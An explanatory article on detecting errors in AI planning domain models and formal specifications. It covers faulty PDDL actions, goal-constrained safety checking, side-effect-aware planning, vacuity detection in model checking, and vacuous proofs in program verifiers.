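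The three-step delivery is therefore still valid in both faulty models. A planner that accepts any plan might return it, which would hide the mistake, but one that minimises the number of steps has to return a faulty plan. If the author instead forgets an add effect, so that driving does not make "van at y" true, no plan exists, and the author at least knows that something is wrong.

Linköping University advises students to find the faulty action by reducing the goal to something trivial, such as holding one crate, and then adding the other requirements back one at a time. In the delivery problem, a plan for "parcel at customer" alone should take two steps, so a one-step plan suggests that the hand-over action is faulty. This test would not reveal the missing delete effect, because the shortest plan in that model also has two steps.

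Other mistakes are harder to see. In PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, "crate1 crate2 - crate" declares two crates. Without the space after the hyphen, "crate1 crate2 -crate" declares three objects, one of them named "-crate", and VAL's parser reports no error. Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, describe domain modelling as tedious and error-prone, and note that most of the software for it offers little beyond features such as syntax highlighting.

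### Errors in competition domains

Experts make these mistakes too. In *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains* (2007), Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues examined 13 domains from the International Planning Competitions of 2002, 2004 and 2006 to see whether any required two actions to run at the same time. They also found several modelling errors, including two in Rovers, a domain about planetary vehicles that collect samples. Actions in Rovers have durations, and an effect can occur at the start or end of an action.

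Each rover has a store, which should be either full or empty. Emptying it takes one unit of time, and the model changes "full" to "empty" only at the end. Until then the store counts as full, so a second emptying action can begin. When the first one ends, the store is empty and the rover can start taking a sample, which will fill the store. The second emptying action then ends and marks the store as empty again. Finally the sampling ends and marks it as full, so the store is both full and empty. Deleting "full" at the start of the emptying action would have prevented this.

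The other error concerns the rover's battery, which should hold at most 80 units of energy. The modeller never represented the free space left in the battery, so a rover can store any amount. Long (2003) explains that planners in the 2002 competition had to minimise the total duration in this version of Rovers. The organisers expected this to reward economical use of energy, because recharging takes a long time and keeps the rover in one place. A battery without a limit weakens that incentive.

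Cushing and colleagues show that the Rovers model admits such plans, but they do not report that any competing planner returned one. Documented cases of planners exploiting modelling errors are scarce, both in competitions and in deployed systems. One plausible reason is that such plans pass validation and score well, so nobody has cause to read them closely. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) says the errors in competition tasks cause a different harm, making planners slow to solve the tasks or unable to solve them.

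The same paper describes a way to find such errors. Its algorithm derives invariants, which are statements that remain true whatever actions take place, and a domain expert compares them with those that should hold. For Rovers, the expert expects "a store is either full or empty". The algorithm does not produce this invariant, and finding out why leads to the emptying action. In the delivery example, "the van is in exactly one place" is an invariant of the correct model, and the missing delete effect breaks it. The check would not reveal the missing precondition, because a hand-over at the depot still leaves the van in one place and the parcel in another.

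Modellers sometimes make their models too strict, and may do so on purpose. Chrpa and Vallati, in *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, call a domain model complete if every solution in the model is a solution in the real world and vice versa, that is, if S and I are equal. They describe teams in a 2016 modelling competition whose models of a dungeon game were not complete. In the game, the hero dies after entering a monster's room without a sword, or after doing anything except disarming the trap in a room that has one. The hero needs empty hands to disarm a trap.

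The teams wrote two versions of the "move" action that left out the fatal moves. One let a hero with a sword enter only rooms without traps, and the other let a hero without a sword enter only rooms without monsters. This spares the planner many dead ends, but Chrpa and Vallati point out that the models no longer match the rules of the game and may be hard to adapt if the rules change. For example, if a later version let the journey end in a room with a trap, a hero could arrive there with a sword and stop, but the teams' models would exclude that plan.

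### Searching a domain model for a bad state

An author who can describe a bad state can check whether the model allows it by making it the planner's goal. Any plan the planner finds shows how the model can reach that state. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the state is unreachable in the model. Researchers have used this method to look for flaws in computer networks and cryptographic protocols.

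Pozanco and colleagues give the example of a workflow for approving clients' applications, of the kind an office worker with no training in planning might write. At the start, the client has submitted all documents and somebody has raised concerns about the client. The workflow's author suspects that an application could end up both escalated for further attention and approved, which should never happen. A planner given that combination as its goal returns a three-step plan.

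| Step | Why the model allows it | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| submit application | the documents are in | application complete |
| escalate | there are concerns about the client | escalated |
| approve directly | the application is complete | approval granted |

Each step looks reasonable alone. The flaw is that direct approval depends on whether the application is complete and ignores the escalation.

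Pozanco and colleagues mention two fixes. One removes "escalated" from the effects of the escalation step, and the other adds "safe client" to the preconditions of direct approval. Either makes the bad state unreachable, but the first does so only by no longer recording the escalation, so a client about whom there are concerns could still get direct approval. The second prevents that approval, which is presumably what the office wanted.

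A planner cannot choose between these fixes, because both satisfy the property the author wrote. A local change can also open a new route to a bad state elsewhere in the workflow, so the author has to repeat the search after each edit. Pozanco and colleagues' algorithms propose such edits, and *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models for this.

### Which counterexamples count

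The workflow search checks whether people following the rules could reach a bad state. This check may be too broad for a domain model that only a planner will use. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that an unsafe sequence of actions matters only if a planner could return it as a plan.

Their first example is a microwave oven. The safety property is that the oven never enters an error state, and the goal is to heat food. A model checker given only the property returns a single action, "start oven", which leads to an error because the door is still open. But starting the oven with the door open does not heat anything and is not part of any plan that does. The plan for heating food is "close door, start oven", which causes no error.

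Shrinah and Eder found the same problem in earlier work by Smith and colleagues, who had used the model checker Spin on a planning model for a space mission. The planner's goal was to schedule five activities that produced data. Their data went into a buffer that held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. Spin found a schedule that ran those two first, while the buffer was still empty, which left no room for the fifth data-producing activity. Shrinah and Eder argue that no sound planner would have returned this schedule, because it doesn't achieve the goal. A designer who treats such a result as a real fault may add unnecessary restrictions that exclude good plans.

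Shrinah and Eder therefore count a sequence of actions as a valid counterexample only if it violates the safety property, reaches the goal, and would not reach the goal with any one or more of its actions left out.

To make a model checker look for such sequences, they change both the property and the model. Let p be the safety condition and g the goal. Instead of G p ("p always holds"), the model checker receives the property

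not (F (not p) and F g),

which fails on exactly those runs where p is false at some point and g is true at some point. A run could still reach the goal safely and do something dangerous afterwards, so Shrinah and Eder also add "g is false" as a condition on every transition. The model then stops as soon as it reaches the goal. If the checker finds a violation, p failed no later than the moment when the goal was reached. If an exhaustive search finds none, p holds throughout every run that reaches the goal, or in symbols, F g → G p.

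This construction does not enforce the condition against unnecessary actions. Suppose the microwave also has a reset button that returns it from the error state to the start. The sequence "start oven, reset, close door, start oven" heats the food after causing an error, so the model checker could return it. Under Shrinah and Eder's definition, it is not a valid counterexample, because the last two actions are enough. The author has to check for such detours separately. If the model checker finds no counterexample, no extra check is needed, because the result also covers sequences with detours.

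Ignoring detours is also debatable. Sound planners can return plans with unnecessary actions, and Shrinah and Eder limit their method to planners that are guaranteed not to. Any other planner might return the route through the error state as a plan.

Shrinah and Eder ran four checks on their main example, a cave-diving domain from the 2014 competition, simplified to one diver. Each swim between neighbouring locations and each photo uses up one oxygen tank. The diver can carry four tanks and can surface only at the entrance. The safety property is that whenever the diver is in the water away from the entrance, there is a full tank in hand or at that location.

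| What the tool had to find | Result |
|---|---|
| any violation | the diver takes one tank, swims to the first location and is stranded |
| a violation and a photo | the diver takes two tanks, swims there, takes the photo and is stranded |
| a violation, a photo and a return to the surface, without stopping at the goal | the diver takes four tanks, completes the dive, goes back in and is stranded |
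| the same, but stopping at the goal | no counterexample |

Shrinah and Eder ran the third check with Spin alone and the others with both Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL, to which they gave the negated safety property as an extra requirement on the plan. In the last check, both tools searched exhaustively and found no plan that violated the safety property, so Shrinah and Eder conclude that the model is safe for this goal.

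That conclusion depends heavily on the goal. The actions still allow a diver to swim in with too little oxygen, but the goal requires the diver to return to the surface, which a stranded diver can never do. If a colleague reuses the domain model with a goal that requires only the photo, fatal dives are no longer excluded. Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that each result holds for one goal and one initial state, and they suggest repeating the check for every goal the planner might receive. This is practical when there are few goals. Otherwise, a modeller might prefer the ordinary check and accept some irrelevant counterexamples.

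Their experiments measured how many states the tools had to examine in artificial models made of counters. The first model had four counters running from 0 to 31, and each action raised or lowered one counter by one. The goal was for a particular counter to reach 14, and the error was the same counter reaching a different value. When the error value was below 14, the goal-constrained check examined more states than the ordinary one because it had to continue to the goal after finding the error. When the error value was above 14, the ordinary check reported an error that lay beyond the goal. The goal-constrained check correctly reported no error, but only after an exhaustive search.

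The second model had five counters and no errors. Spin examined fewer states with the goal constraint because its search did not continue past the goal, although the reduction shrank as the goal moved further away. MIPS-XXL examined more states with the constraint than without it once the goal was more than three steps away, because translating the safety property made the planning problem larger. These results show that the method is feasible on small models and how it affects the number of states examined. They do not measure how often ordinary counterexamples mislead designers, although avoiding this problem is the main reason for using the method.

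### Correct actions and an incomplete goal

The diver takes a photo and never comes back because the goal is incomplete, not because the actions are wrong. In the simplified model, getting the photo takes at least five actions: preparing each of two tanks, entering the water, swimming and taking the picture. Every five-action plan that gets the photo leaves the diver without oxygen, so a planner that minimises the number of steps must return such a plan.

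Klassen and colleagues address cases where the person writing a goal cannot list everything it should mention. They define a side effect as any change a plan makes to the state that is not specified in the goal, and suggest that a planner without better information should minimize side effects. The simplest of the three kinds they define is the fluent side effect, where a fluent is a fact that can change. A plan has one for every fact outside the goal whose value differs between the start and end of the plan.

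In the delivery example, suppose the author asks only for "parcel at customer" and forgets to mention the van. The shortest plan, driving out and handing over the parcel, has three fluent side effects: the van is at the customer's house, the van is not at the depot, and the parcel is not in the van. Driving back undoes the first two, so a planner that minimises fluent side effects returns the van to the depot.

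Counting changed facts treats a van in the wrong place and an empty van as equally bad. Klassen and colleagues argue that what makes a side effect negative is often its impact on others, so their other two definitions concern agents who act after the plan has finished. A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have achieved some goal from the initial state using its own actions but no longer can. It has a policy side effect if a particular policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, would have led the agent to the goal before but no longer does. Blocking a goal also blocks every policy that used to reach it, but an agent whose usual policy is blocked may still have another way to reach the goal.

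Their example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory in the Canadian wilderness. The truck contaminates every cell it touches with oil, and animals cannot enter contaminated cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three cells, however, and a more careful plan uses this to keep the tree and the fountain reachable, so that only the wood is blocked. This plan still has two policy side effects, because the raccoon can no longer follow its original path to the fountain.

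Ordinary planners can find such plans because Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one with action costs. To minimise changed facts, they add an action called "end", which becomes available once the goal holds and rules out any further ordinary actions. For every fact outside the goal, the plan must then include one of two bookkeeping actions. One has cost 0 and requires the fact to have its initial value, and the other has cost 1 and requires the fact to have changed. The total cost equals the number of fluent side effects, so a lowest-cost plan has the fewest.

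In the delivery example, the two-step plan costs 3 and the plan with the return trip costs 1. Ordinary actions cost nothing in the translated problem, so the planner would also take a hundred-step detour to avoid changing a single fact.

The translation for blocked goals is more elaborate. Once the truck has reached the factory, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then acts as each animal in turn, trying to reach that animal's goal, and restores the saved state before the next attempt. Success adds no penalty, while giving up adds a penalty equal to the weight the author assigned to the goal. For policies, the translation works backwards through the other agent's plan to find the conditions under which its remaining actions would still succeed, and adds a penalty if none of those conditions holds.

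Klassen and colleagues tested the three translations on the truck problem and on adaptations of three competition domains. The technical report *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes the adaptations. In one, several robots paint floor tiles, and no robot can stand on a painted tile, so one robot can block another's path. The table totals the results for the ten distinct problems. It omits two others that only added irrelevant objects to one of the ten. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

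| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Blocked policies (of 52) | Blocked goals (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no side effects (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| blocked policies | – | 11 | – |
| blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising changed facts was a poor substitute for considering the other agents. In the truck problem, it reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals remained blocked. In one of the floor-painting problems, it reduced the number from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had not blocked. Minimising blocked goals directly left only one goal blocked across all ten problems, in the truck problem. Klassen and colleagues caution that the numbers depend strongly on the choice of domains, and in these domains agents can easily get in each other's way.

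The improvement also makes planning slower. Standard planning needed at most half a second per problem, while planning to preserve goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. Planning time also depends on the number of objects, including those irrelevant to the task. In a storage problem, adding two duplicates of every object except the agents raised the time needed to find a plan with the fewest changed facts from 7 seconds to more than 160.

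The method requires somebody to list the goals that other agents might have, and that list can also be incomplete. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt the environment further and so prevent other agents from achieving unlisted ones. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the plan has finished, and it covers only what they can do immediately afterwards, not a longer series of goals.

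Klassen and colleagues note that classical planning research seems to have overlooked incomplete goals, and suggest that its hand-made domain models may be the reason. People usually design a model for one task and include only the facts that task needs, so the model cannot represent many side effects, though models learned from data may change this. If a model has no fact for whether a vase is broken, a plan that breaks the vase and a plan that spares it can end in the same state. No goal or cost can then distinguish the two plans until the author adds that fact.

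## Checking whether a verified property passed for an empty reason

Gaps in a model can also mislead someone using a model checker. If no request ever occurs in the model, the checker reports that "every request is eventually granted" holds, just as it would for a system that receives requests and grants them all.

Model checkers give the specification's author a counterexample when a property fails, but most return no example when it holds, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003). The author therefore can't tell a real success from a vacuous pass, in which the property holds although part of it had no influence on the result.

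### A machine that never receives a request

Suppose a machine has two states, "idle" and "self-test", and alternates between them forever. Neither state contains a request or a grant. The author checks the request property, written AG(req → AF grant). An implication is true whenever its condition is false, and req is false in both states, so the property holds. It would hold even if the designer had forgotten to build the part that issues grants.

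The machine is in S, the set of systems that pass, although the author would hardly accept it. The fix depends on why no request occurs. The model of the machine's surroundings may leave out requests that the real machine receives, in which case the check doesn't cover how the machine answers them. A design error may block the request line. Or the author may have misspelled the signal's name, so that the property refers to a signal that nothing sets.

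Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure in a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor. The antecedent is the "if" part of an implication. A simple safeguard is to check a second property, EF req, which holds if at least one run reaches a request. As far as Armoni and colleagues knew in 2003, such hand-written checks were still the usual practice in industry.

Hand-written checks protect only the parts of a property that the author thinks of. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research lab in Haifa proposed a general definition of a vacuous pass and an automatic test for it. A property passes vacuously if it holds and contains a subformula (a part that is itself a formula) that could be changed in any way without affecting the result. For the two-state machine, "AF grant" is such a subformula, because the property would still hold if the author replaced "a grant follows"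 with "a grant never follows".

### Replacing one part at a time

There are infinitely many ways to change a subformula, so nobody can try them all. In 1999 Kupferman and Vardi showed that, for each occurrence of a subformula, it is enough to try the one change that makes the property hardest to satisfy. That change depends on the occurrence's polarity, which is positive if the occurrence is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Since "req → AF grant" means "not req, or AF grant", grant has positive polarity and req has negative polarity.

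The property is easier to satisfy when grant is true at more moments, so the hardest replacement for grant is the constant "false". If the property still holds with "false" in place of grant, it holds with any replacement. For req, the hardest replacement is "true", because more requests create more obligations.

The test produces two new properties. Replacing grant with "false" gives AG(req → AF false), which simplifies to AG(not req), or "no request ever occurs", because "false" never holds. Replacing req with "true" gives AG AF grant, or "there is always another grant to come". If the original property holds and either of these also holds, the pass is vacuous. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* (2008) gives the same two properties for a version of the example that describes single runs.

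The table applies the test to the two-state machine and to two arbiters, devices that allocate access to a shared resource. The on-demand arbiter issues a grant only after a request, and requests may stop. The rotating arbiter issues a grant at every second step, whether or not there has been a request.

| System | AG(req → AF grant) | AG(not req) | AG AF grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-state machine | holds | holds | fails |
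| on-demand arbiter | holds | fails | fails |
| rotating arbiter | holds | fails | holds |

Only the on-demand arbiter passes non-vacuously. The rotating arbiter's pass is vacuous because req does not affect whether the property holds, even though requests arrive and receive grants. The hand-written check EF req would not reveal this. Whether it is a fault depends on what the author wanted. Fixed turns may be fine for a shared data bus, but not for a door lock, which would open at regular intervals whether or not anyone requested it.

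When a replaced property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample that the property's author can inspect. For the on-demand arbiter, the counterexample to "no request ever occurs" is a run that reaches a request. Because the original property holds, every continuation of that run must contain a grant. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness, since it satisfies the property in a case where the property requires a grant. The author may notice from the run, for example, that the grant arrives far too late. Their method produced witnesses only for properties about all runs. Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004), extended it to all of CTL, the logic that pairs every temporal operator with "on every run" or "on some run".

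### How often properties pass vacuously

In the best-known estimate, Beer and colleagues at the IBM laboratory wrote that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs on a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment. Later papers on vacuity often quote this statement, but the quotations are not further evidence for it. The 20% figure summarises one group's experience and is given without a count of designs or properties. It also covers only first runs, when a model is likely to contain the most mistakes.

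In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 properties on 88 models, ranging from bus protocols to tic-tac-toe. Of these properties, 470 held, and 100 of those held vacuously (17% of all the properties and 21% of those that held).

Vacuity was common in both settings, but these percentages are not directly comparable with IBM's 20% because Purandare and Somenzi used a more thorough test. They replaced every smallest part of each property in turn, whereas the IBM algorithm replaced only one subformula per property and accepted only properties of a restricted form. When they ran the IBM algorithm on the 411 properties it could handle, it found 34 vacuous passes, or 8%. Their models were also not a sample of new hardware designs on a first run.

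The passes were also unevenly spread across models. The thorough test generated 2,880 replaced properties, of which 547 held, and 335 of those came from five of the 88 models. An author may therefore find a great deal of vacuity in one model even after finding none in most others.

A floating-point multiplier shows what the IBM algorithm could miss. The multiplier needs three clock cycles for each operation, so a natural property to check is "if p holds now, q holds three steps later". The IBM algorithm replaces q with "false". The new property fails at once because p holds in the first cycle, so the algorithm reports no problem.

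One of the multiplier's properties concerned denormals, very small numbers in a special format that the design does not support. It required that if an operation starts and neither input is a denormal, the output is not a denormal. Purandare and Somenzi tried 24 replacements in this property, and 20 of the resulting properties held. When they investigated why, they found that the model of the environment never gave the multiplier's "start" input a value, and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was never a denormal, so the property did not need its condition.

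### What the test costs

A property with n parts yields up to n replaced properties, each about as long as the original, so the work of checking them separately grows with the square of the property's length. Purandare and Somenzi reduced this work by evaluating all the versions together, from the smallest parts upwards, and reusing the results they share. A replaced property is stricter than the original, so any state that satisfies it also satisfies the original, and the algorithm can start from these states when it evaluates the original. In most of their experiments, the combined check took little longer than ordinary model checking, and it was occasionally faster.

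Armoni and colleagues tested properties of Intel processors by replacing subformulas of every size and checking the resulting properties with Intel's model checker, Forecast.

| Property | Replaced versions | Versions that held | Time for the original (s) | Time for the replaced versions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check internal sig | 5 | 1 | 1,936 | 2,051 |
| lsd indication | 17 | 5 | 1,699 | 2,265 |
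| directive | 4 | 0 | 611 | 16,132 |
| forbidden start | 2 | 0 | 532 | 1,859 |
| nested start | 22 | 13 | 737 | 11,017 |
| pilot session | 129 | unknown | 5,429 | timed out after 67,126 |
| new code | 31 | 1 | 1,265 | 1,765 |

The extra time ranged from about 1 to 26 times that of the original check, and the tool failed on one property. Armoni and colleagues chose these seven properties to illustrate performance, so the table is weak evidence about the average case.

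A bounded model checker, which searches for counterexamples up to a given length, can shorten the wait. It is good at showing that a property fails, and whoever wrote the original property hopes that the replaced versions fail. Intel's bounded checker, Thunder, refuted all four replaced versions of "directive" in 25 seconds, where Forecast had taken four and a half hours. Thunder could not confirm that a replaced property holds. On "lsd indication" it was still running after eight hours, but by then it had refuted every version except the five that did hold.

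The order of the checks matters too. If a large part of a property has no influence, nothing inside that part has any either, so someone checking only whether the pass is vacuous can replace just the smallest parts. Armoni and colleagues recommend working from the largest parts down because this gives a more readable explanation, although it takes about twice as many runs in the worst case. In one Intel property, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at a constant value. Replacing the whole expression that contained the signal made the mistake easy to see, but replacing a single signal inside it left a long formula that was hard to read.

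### When a subformula occurs more than once

The polarity test can give the wrong answer because it treats each occurrence of a subformula separately. The property G(p → p), "whenever p holds, p holds", is true of every system, so p has no influence on it. But replacing the left p with "true" gives "p always holds", and replacing the right p with "false" gives "p never holds". Both of these properties fail in a system where p is sometimes true and sometimes false, so the test reports a genuine pass.

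Replacing both occurrences with the same constant leads to the opposite error. For example, G(lamp → X lamp) requires a lamp to stay on once it is on. The property holds in every system if both occurrences are replaced with "true", and also if both are replaced with "false". But the lamp does matter, because the property fails if the lamp is on at one moment and off at the next. Since one occurrence has negative polarity and the other positive, using the same constant for both never makes the property as hard to satisfy as possible.

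This was a practical problem at Intel, whose specification language includes operators such as exclusive or. "Exactly one of a and b" means "a and not b, or b and not a", so a has both polarities even if it appears only once in the specification.

Armoni and colleagues replace all occurrences of the subformula with a new signal x that can take any value at any moment. If the property holds for every possible behaviour of x, the subformula does not affect the result. "Whenever x holds, x holds" is true however x behaves, so G(p → p) is vacuous, but "Once x is on, it stays on" is false for some behaviours of x, so the lamp does affect the result. The test requires only adding x to the model and running an ordinary model checker.

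They call this trace vacuity, because x can vary along a run (a trace) even when the run returns to the same state of the model. They considered tying x to the model's states, so that it has the same value on every visit to a state, but this makes the verdict depend on irrelevant details. For example, if the model has a single state, in which the lamp is on, then x can never change, so the lamp property counts as vacuous. Adding an unrelated signal that is on at the first moment and off ever after gives the model two states. Now x can be on in one and off in the other, so the property is no longer vacuous. The original IBM definition has the same weakness, because the added signal is a new formula that can replace the lamp in the property. Under trace vacuity, the verdict is the same for both models.

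The lamp that is always on also shows why Armoni and colleagues check single occurrences as well as whole subformulas. Under trace vacuity, the lamp matters. But replacing only the left occurrence of "the lamp is on" with "true" gives "the lamp is on at every moment after the first", which holds. The condition "if the lamp is on" was therefore unnecessary, and the author learns that the model never turns the lamp off.

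Trace vacuity can depend on irrelevant details when a property mixes "on every run" with "on some run". Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, replace it with a definition that considers every model whose behaviour matches that of the given model. Checking this definition generally takes far more computation, and for CTL the worst case is exponential in the size of the problem. For properties that use only "on every run", such as the request example, the check is no harder than model checking.

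### Parts that are irrelevant together, and parts the proof never used

An author who removes every part of a property listed as irrelevant can break the property, because each part may be irrelevant only while the others remain. Suppose the property is "at every moment, main power or backup power is on", and in the model both are always on. Replacing either part with "false" leaves the property true, but replacing both leaves "at every moment, false", which no system satisfies. In the two-state machine, by contrast, if the property required both a grant and a log entry after each request, the author could replace both together and the property would still hold.

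Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) call parts of a property mutually vacuous when they are irrelevant together, as distinct from parts that are irrelevant only one at a time. Their method uses additional truth values. The simplest version adds only M, for "matters", and substitutes it for the part under test. "True or M" is true, since M makes no difference, while "false or M" is M. In the two-state machine, "not req" is true in both states, so "not req, or AF M" is true and the grant does not affect the result. If a run reached a request, the result would be M.

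The same calculation works for a property that fails. If the result is "false" rather than M, the property fails whatever the part is. Gurfinkel and Chechik suggest that such a failure may come from a typing error, and that an author who knows the part is irrelevant can sometimes skip the counterexample.

*An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) argues that definitions like these are too broad, because vacuity is a defect in the model checker's justification for its answer. Its test examines that justification, a proof that the model checker generates automatically. This avoids both the longer formulas and the repeated runs. The test is also narrower, because it covers only the proof the model checker produced and not every proof it could have produced.

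### Vacuity without a system

Some specifications are vacuous whatever system the author checks. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), give the example

G(busy → F grant) and G(not busy → F grant).

The system is always either busy or not, so the two halves together mean that there is always another grant to come. In any system, the signal "busy" has no effect on whether the property holds. The author presumably meant the two cases to differ, and may have copied the first half and forgotten to change the ending.

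Fisman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing one of its subformulas with a freely changing signal x gives an equivalent specification. To test for this, a tool searches for a run that satisfies the original but violates the version with x. If no such run exists, the subformula never affects whether the specification holds. For specifications of single runs, this test is no harder than checking whether any run satisfies the specification.

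Fisman and colleagues prove that if every system that satisfies a specification does so vacuously, then at least one subformula matters in none of them. Suppose instead that every subformula matters in some satisfying system, perhaps a different system for each. Combining these systems gives one large system that can start in any of them. It still satisfies the specification, and every subformula matters somewhere in it, so its pass is not vacuous.

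They consider the test most valuable for synthesis, where the specification is the only input and there is no finished design to compare it with. Inherent vacuity covers only conditions that are irrelevant in every possible system, but a synthesized controller can also force a condition to be false when the specification allows it.

One requirement can also make another vacuous. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives an example involving a driver-assistance button. The first requirement says that if somebody presses the button for more than 5 seconds, the assist function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. The second says that nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, so the pair passes a consistency check, but the first requirement's condition never arises. One repair is to limit the 3-second rule to the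 time before startup.

Post and colleagues tested more than 200 requirements for ten components from automotive projects at Bosch. They found one vacuity, showed that eight components had none, and could not analyse the tenth because it was too large for their tool. This is far below IBM's 20%, but the two results are compatible, because checking the requirements alone cannot detect conditions that the design or a bad model of the environment prevents from arising. Those were the main cases at Intel, where Armoni and colleagues found vacuity checks most effective when engineers had simplified a model to make it small enough to check and had accidentally removed something important.

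### Which vacuous passes deserve attention

IBM's claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem is hard to defend for the more thorough tests. Purandare and Somenzi give the example of a model of philosophers who share chopsticks with their neighbours. Each philosopher is thinking or is holding the left chopstick, the right one, or both, and the property forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick. The model stores each philosopher's state as two bits, one per chopstick. The test reported that the property could be shortened to mention only one bit for each philosopher. The shorter property means the same thing, so they class the report as noise.

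Another of their examples lies in between. A circuit tracks the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers. On reset, it sets the minimum to the largest possible number and the maximum to zero. A property about what can follow a reset identified the reset state by all the bits of both numbers, but the test showed that the top bit of each was enough. The circuit had no error, but the researchers learned a new fact they could add to the specification. They judged that most vacuous passes led to better verification in this way, though they did not publish counts of useful and useless reports.

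In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues consider the complaint from the user's side. They cite studies reporting that engineers do not consider every vacuous pass a problem, and observe that under some definitions of vacuity, an engineer may also wait a long time for results that are of no interest. Ben-David co-wrote the 1997 IBM paper, and is partly correcting that earlier work here.

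Their alternative is temporal antecedent failure, introduced in *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007). It extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a property might require that if a request, an acknowledgement and a transfer occur in that order, an end signal follows. Each of the three events may occur somewhere in the model, so checking each event alone finds no problem. But if no acknowledgement ever follows a request, the full sequence never occurs. A model checker already builds an automaton, a small state machine, to track a run's progress through the property. Ben-David and colleagues use this automaton to detect and explain the failure, with a negligible increase in running time.

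They report that in their experience this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. IBM's original claim also rested on experience. The claim is more plausible here, though, because the narrower test does not flag the rotating arbiter, the philosophers or the min-max circuit, where the condition does arise. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. IBM said "always" about an algorithm that made one drastic replacement per property, and later researchers applied the word "vacuous" to much subtler cases.

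The narrower test, which looks for conditions that never arise, also misses some real faults. In the multiplier, the condition of the property about denormals arose in the first clock cycle, so the test would have found nothing. Purandare and Somenzi discovered the overflow only by replacing individual signals.

On the first runs of a new model, an author should probably begin by checking for conditions that never arise, since this check is quick and rarely gives false alarms. The author may already have the software, as *timed vacuity*, a paper on systems that run in continuous time, describes vacuity detection as part of most industrial model-checking tools. Replacing every part of a property takes longer, but is worthwhile for important properties once the model is stable enough that the author won't have to repeat the work the next day. Trace vacuity becomes necessary when a signal occurs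 several times or appears inside an exclusive or.

If the model is too large for exhaustive checking, the author can apply the replacements to a set of test runs. Ball and Kupferman note that a vacuous pass can then mean either that the system itself satisfies the property vacuously or that the tests never triggered the relevant behaviour, in which case the author needs more tests.

Even the thorough test can overlook a condition that never arises. Suppose two clients share the on-demand arbiter, and the property is AG((req1 or req2) → AF grant). By mistake, the model never lets client 2 send a request. Replacing req2 with "true" gives AG AF grant, which fails because requests may stop, so req2 appears to matter. The other replacements also fail, so the test classifies the pass as genuine. If each client has its own property, AG(req2 → AF grant) passes vacuously and the test reports it.

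## Testing whether a specification is strong enough and means what was intended

A property can pass every vacuity check and still be too weak, because it can allow behaviour that its author would reject even when every part of it affects the result. People who verify programs have to watch for both proofs that succeed vacuously and specifications that are too weak.

A program verifier takes a function and its contract, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. It tries to prove that the postcondition holds at the end of every run whose inputs meet the precondition. If no input meets the precondition, there are no such runs, so the proof succeeds whatever the function does.

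A contradiction can also come from another function that the program calls. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Under its contract, a search function returns a position strictly between two given positions. A caller then searches the list [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no function could satisfy the contract. Nobody has written the function yet, so the verifier assumes that its contract holds. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so Dafny proves that the list has 45 at the returned position and, by default, gives no warning.

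### Adding an assertion that should fail

The standard test is to add the line "assert false" and run the verifier again. To prove an assertion, the verifier shows that no permitted run reaches it and violates it. Every run that reaches "assert false" violates it, so the proof can succeed only if no permitted run gets that far. Whoever wrote the specification therefore wants this proof to fail. Tomb and Joshi name Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C as verification tools that automate the test, known in some tools as smoke testing.

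Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Certora's *Vacuity* gives an example rule that requires both x > y and y > x and then asserts false. By default, the tool marks this rule as verified. If the user turns on sanity checks, the tool adds its own "assert false" to every rule and warns about any rule it can still prove.

Real contradictions are usually harder to spot. In an example from Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a rule deposits an amount, transfers it to somebody with an empty account, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. The author used one variable for the context of both calls, including how much money the caller sends. The deposit fails if this sum is zero and the transfer fails if it is not, so no run reaches the assertion. Certora's tool can also look for assertions that are true in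 every state, such as "x < 2 or x ≥ 2", but the company recommends starting with the basic checks because the advanced ones flag some correct rules.

Kani is a verifier for the programming language Rust. Its users write a harness, which looks like an ordinary test but covers every input that their assumptions allow. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues warn in *Kani* (2026) that assuming "false" makes any proof succeed, so people must review assumptions as carefully as the code.

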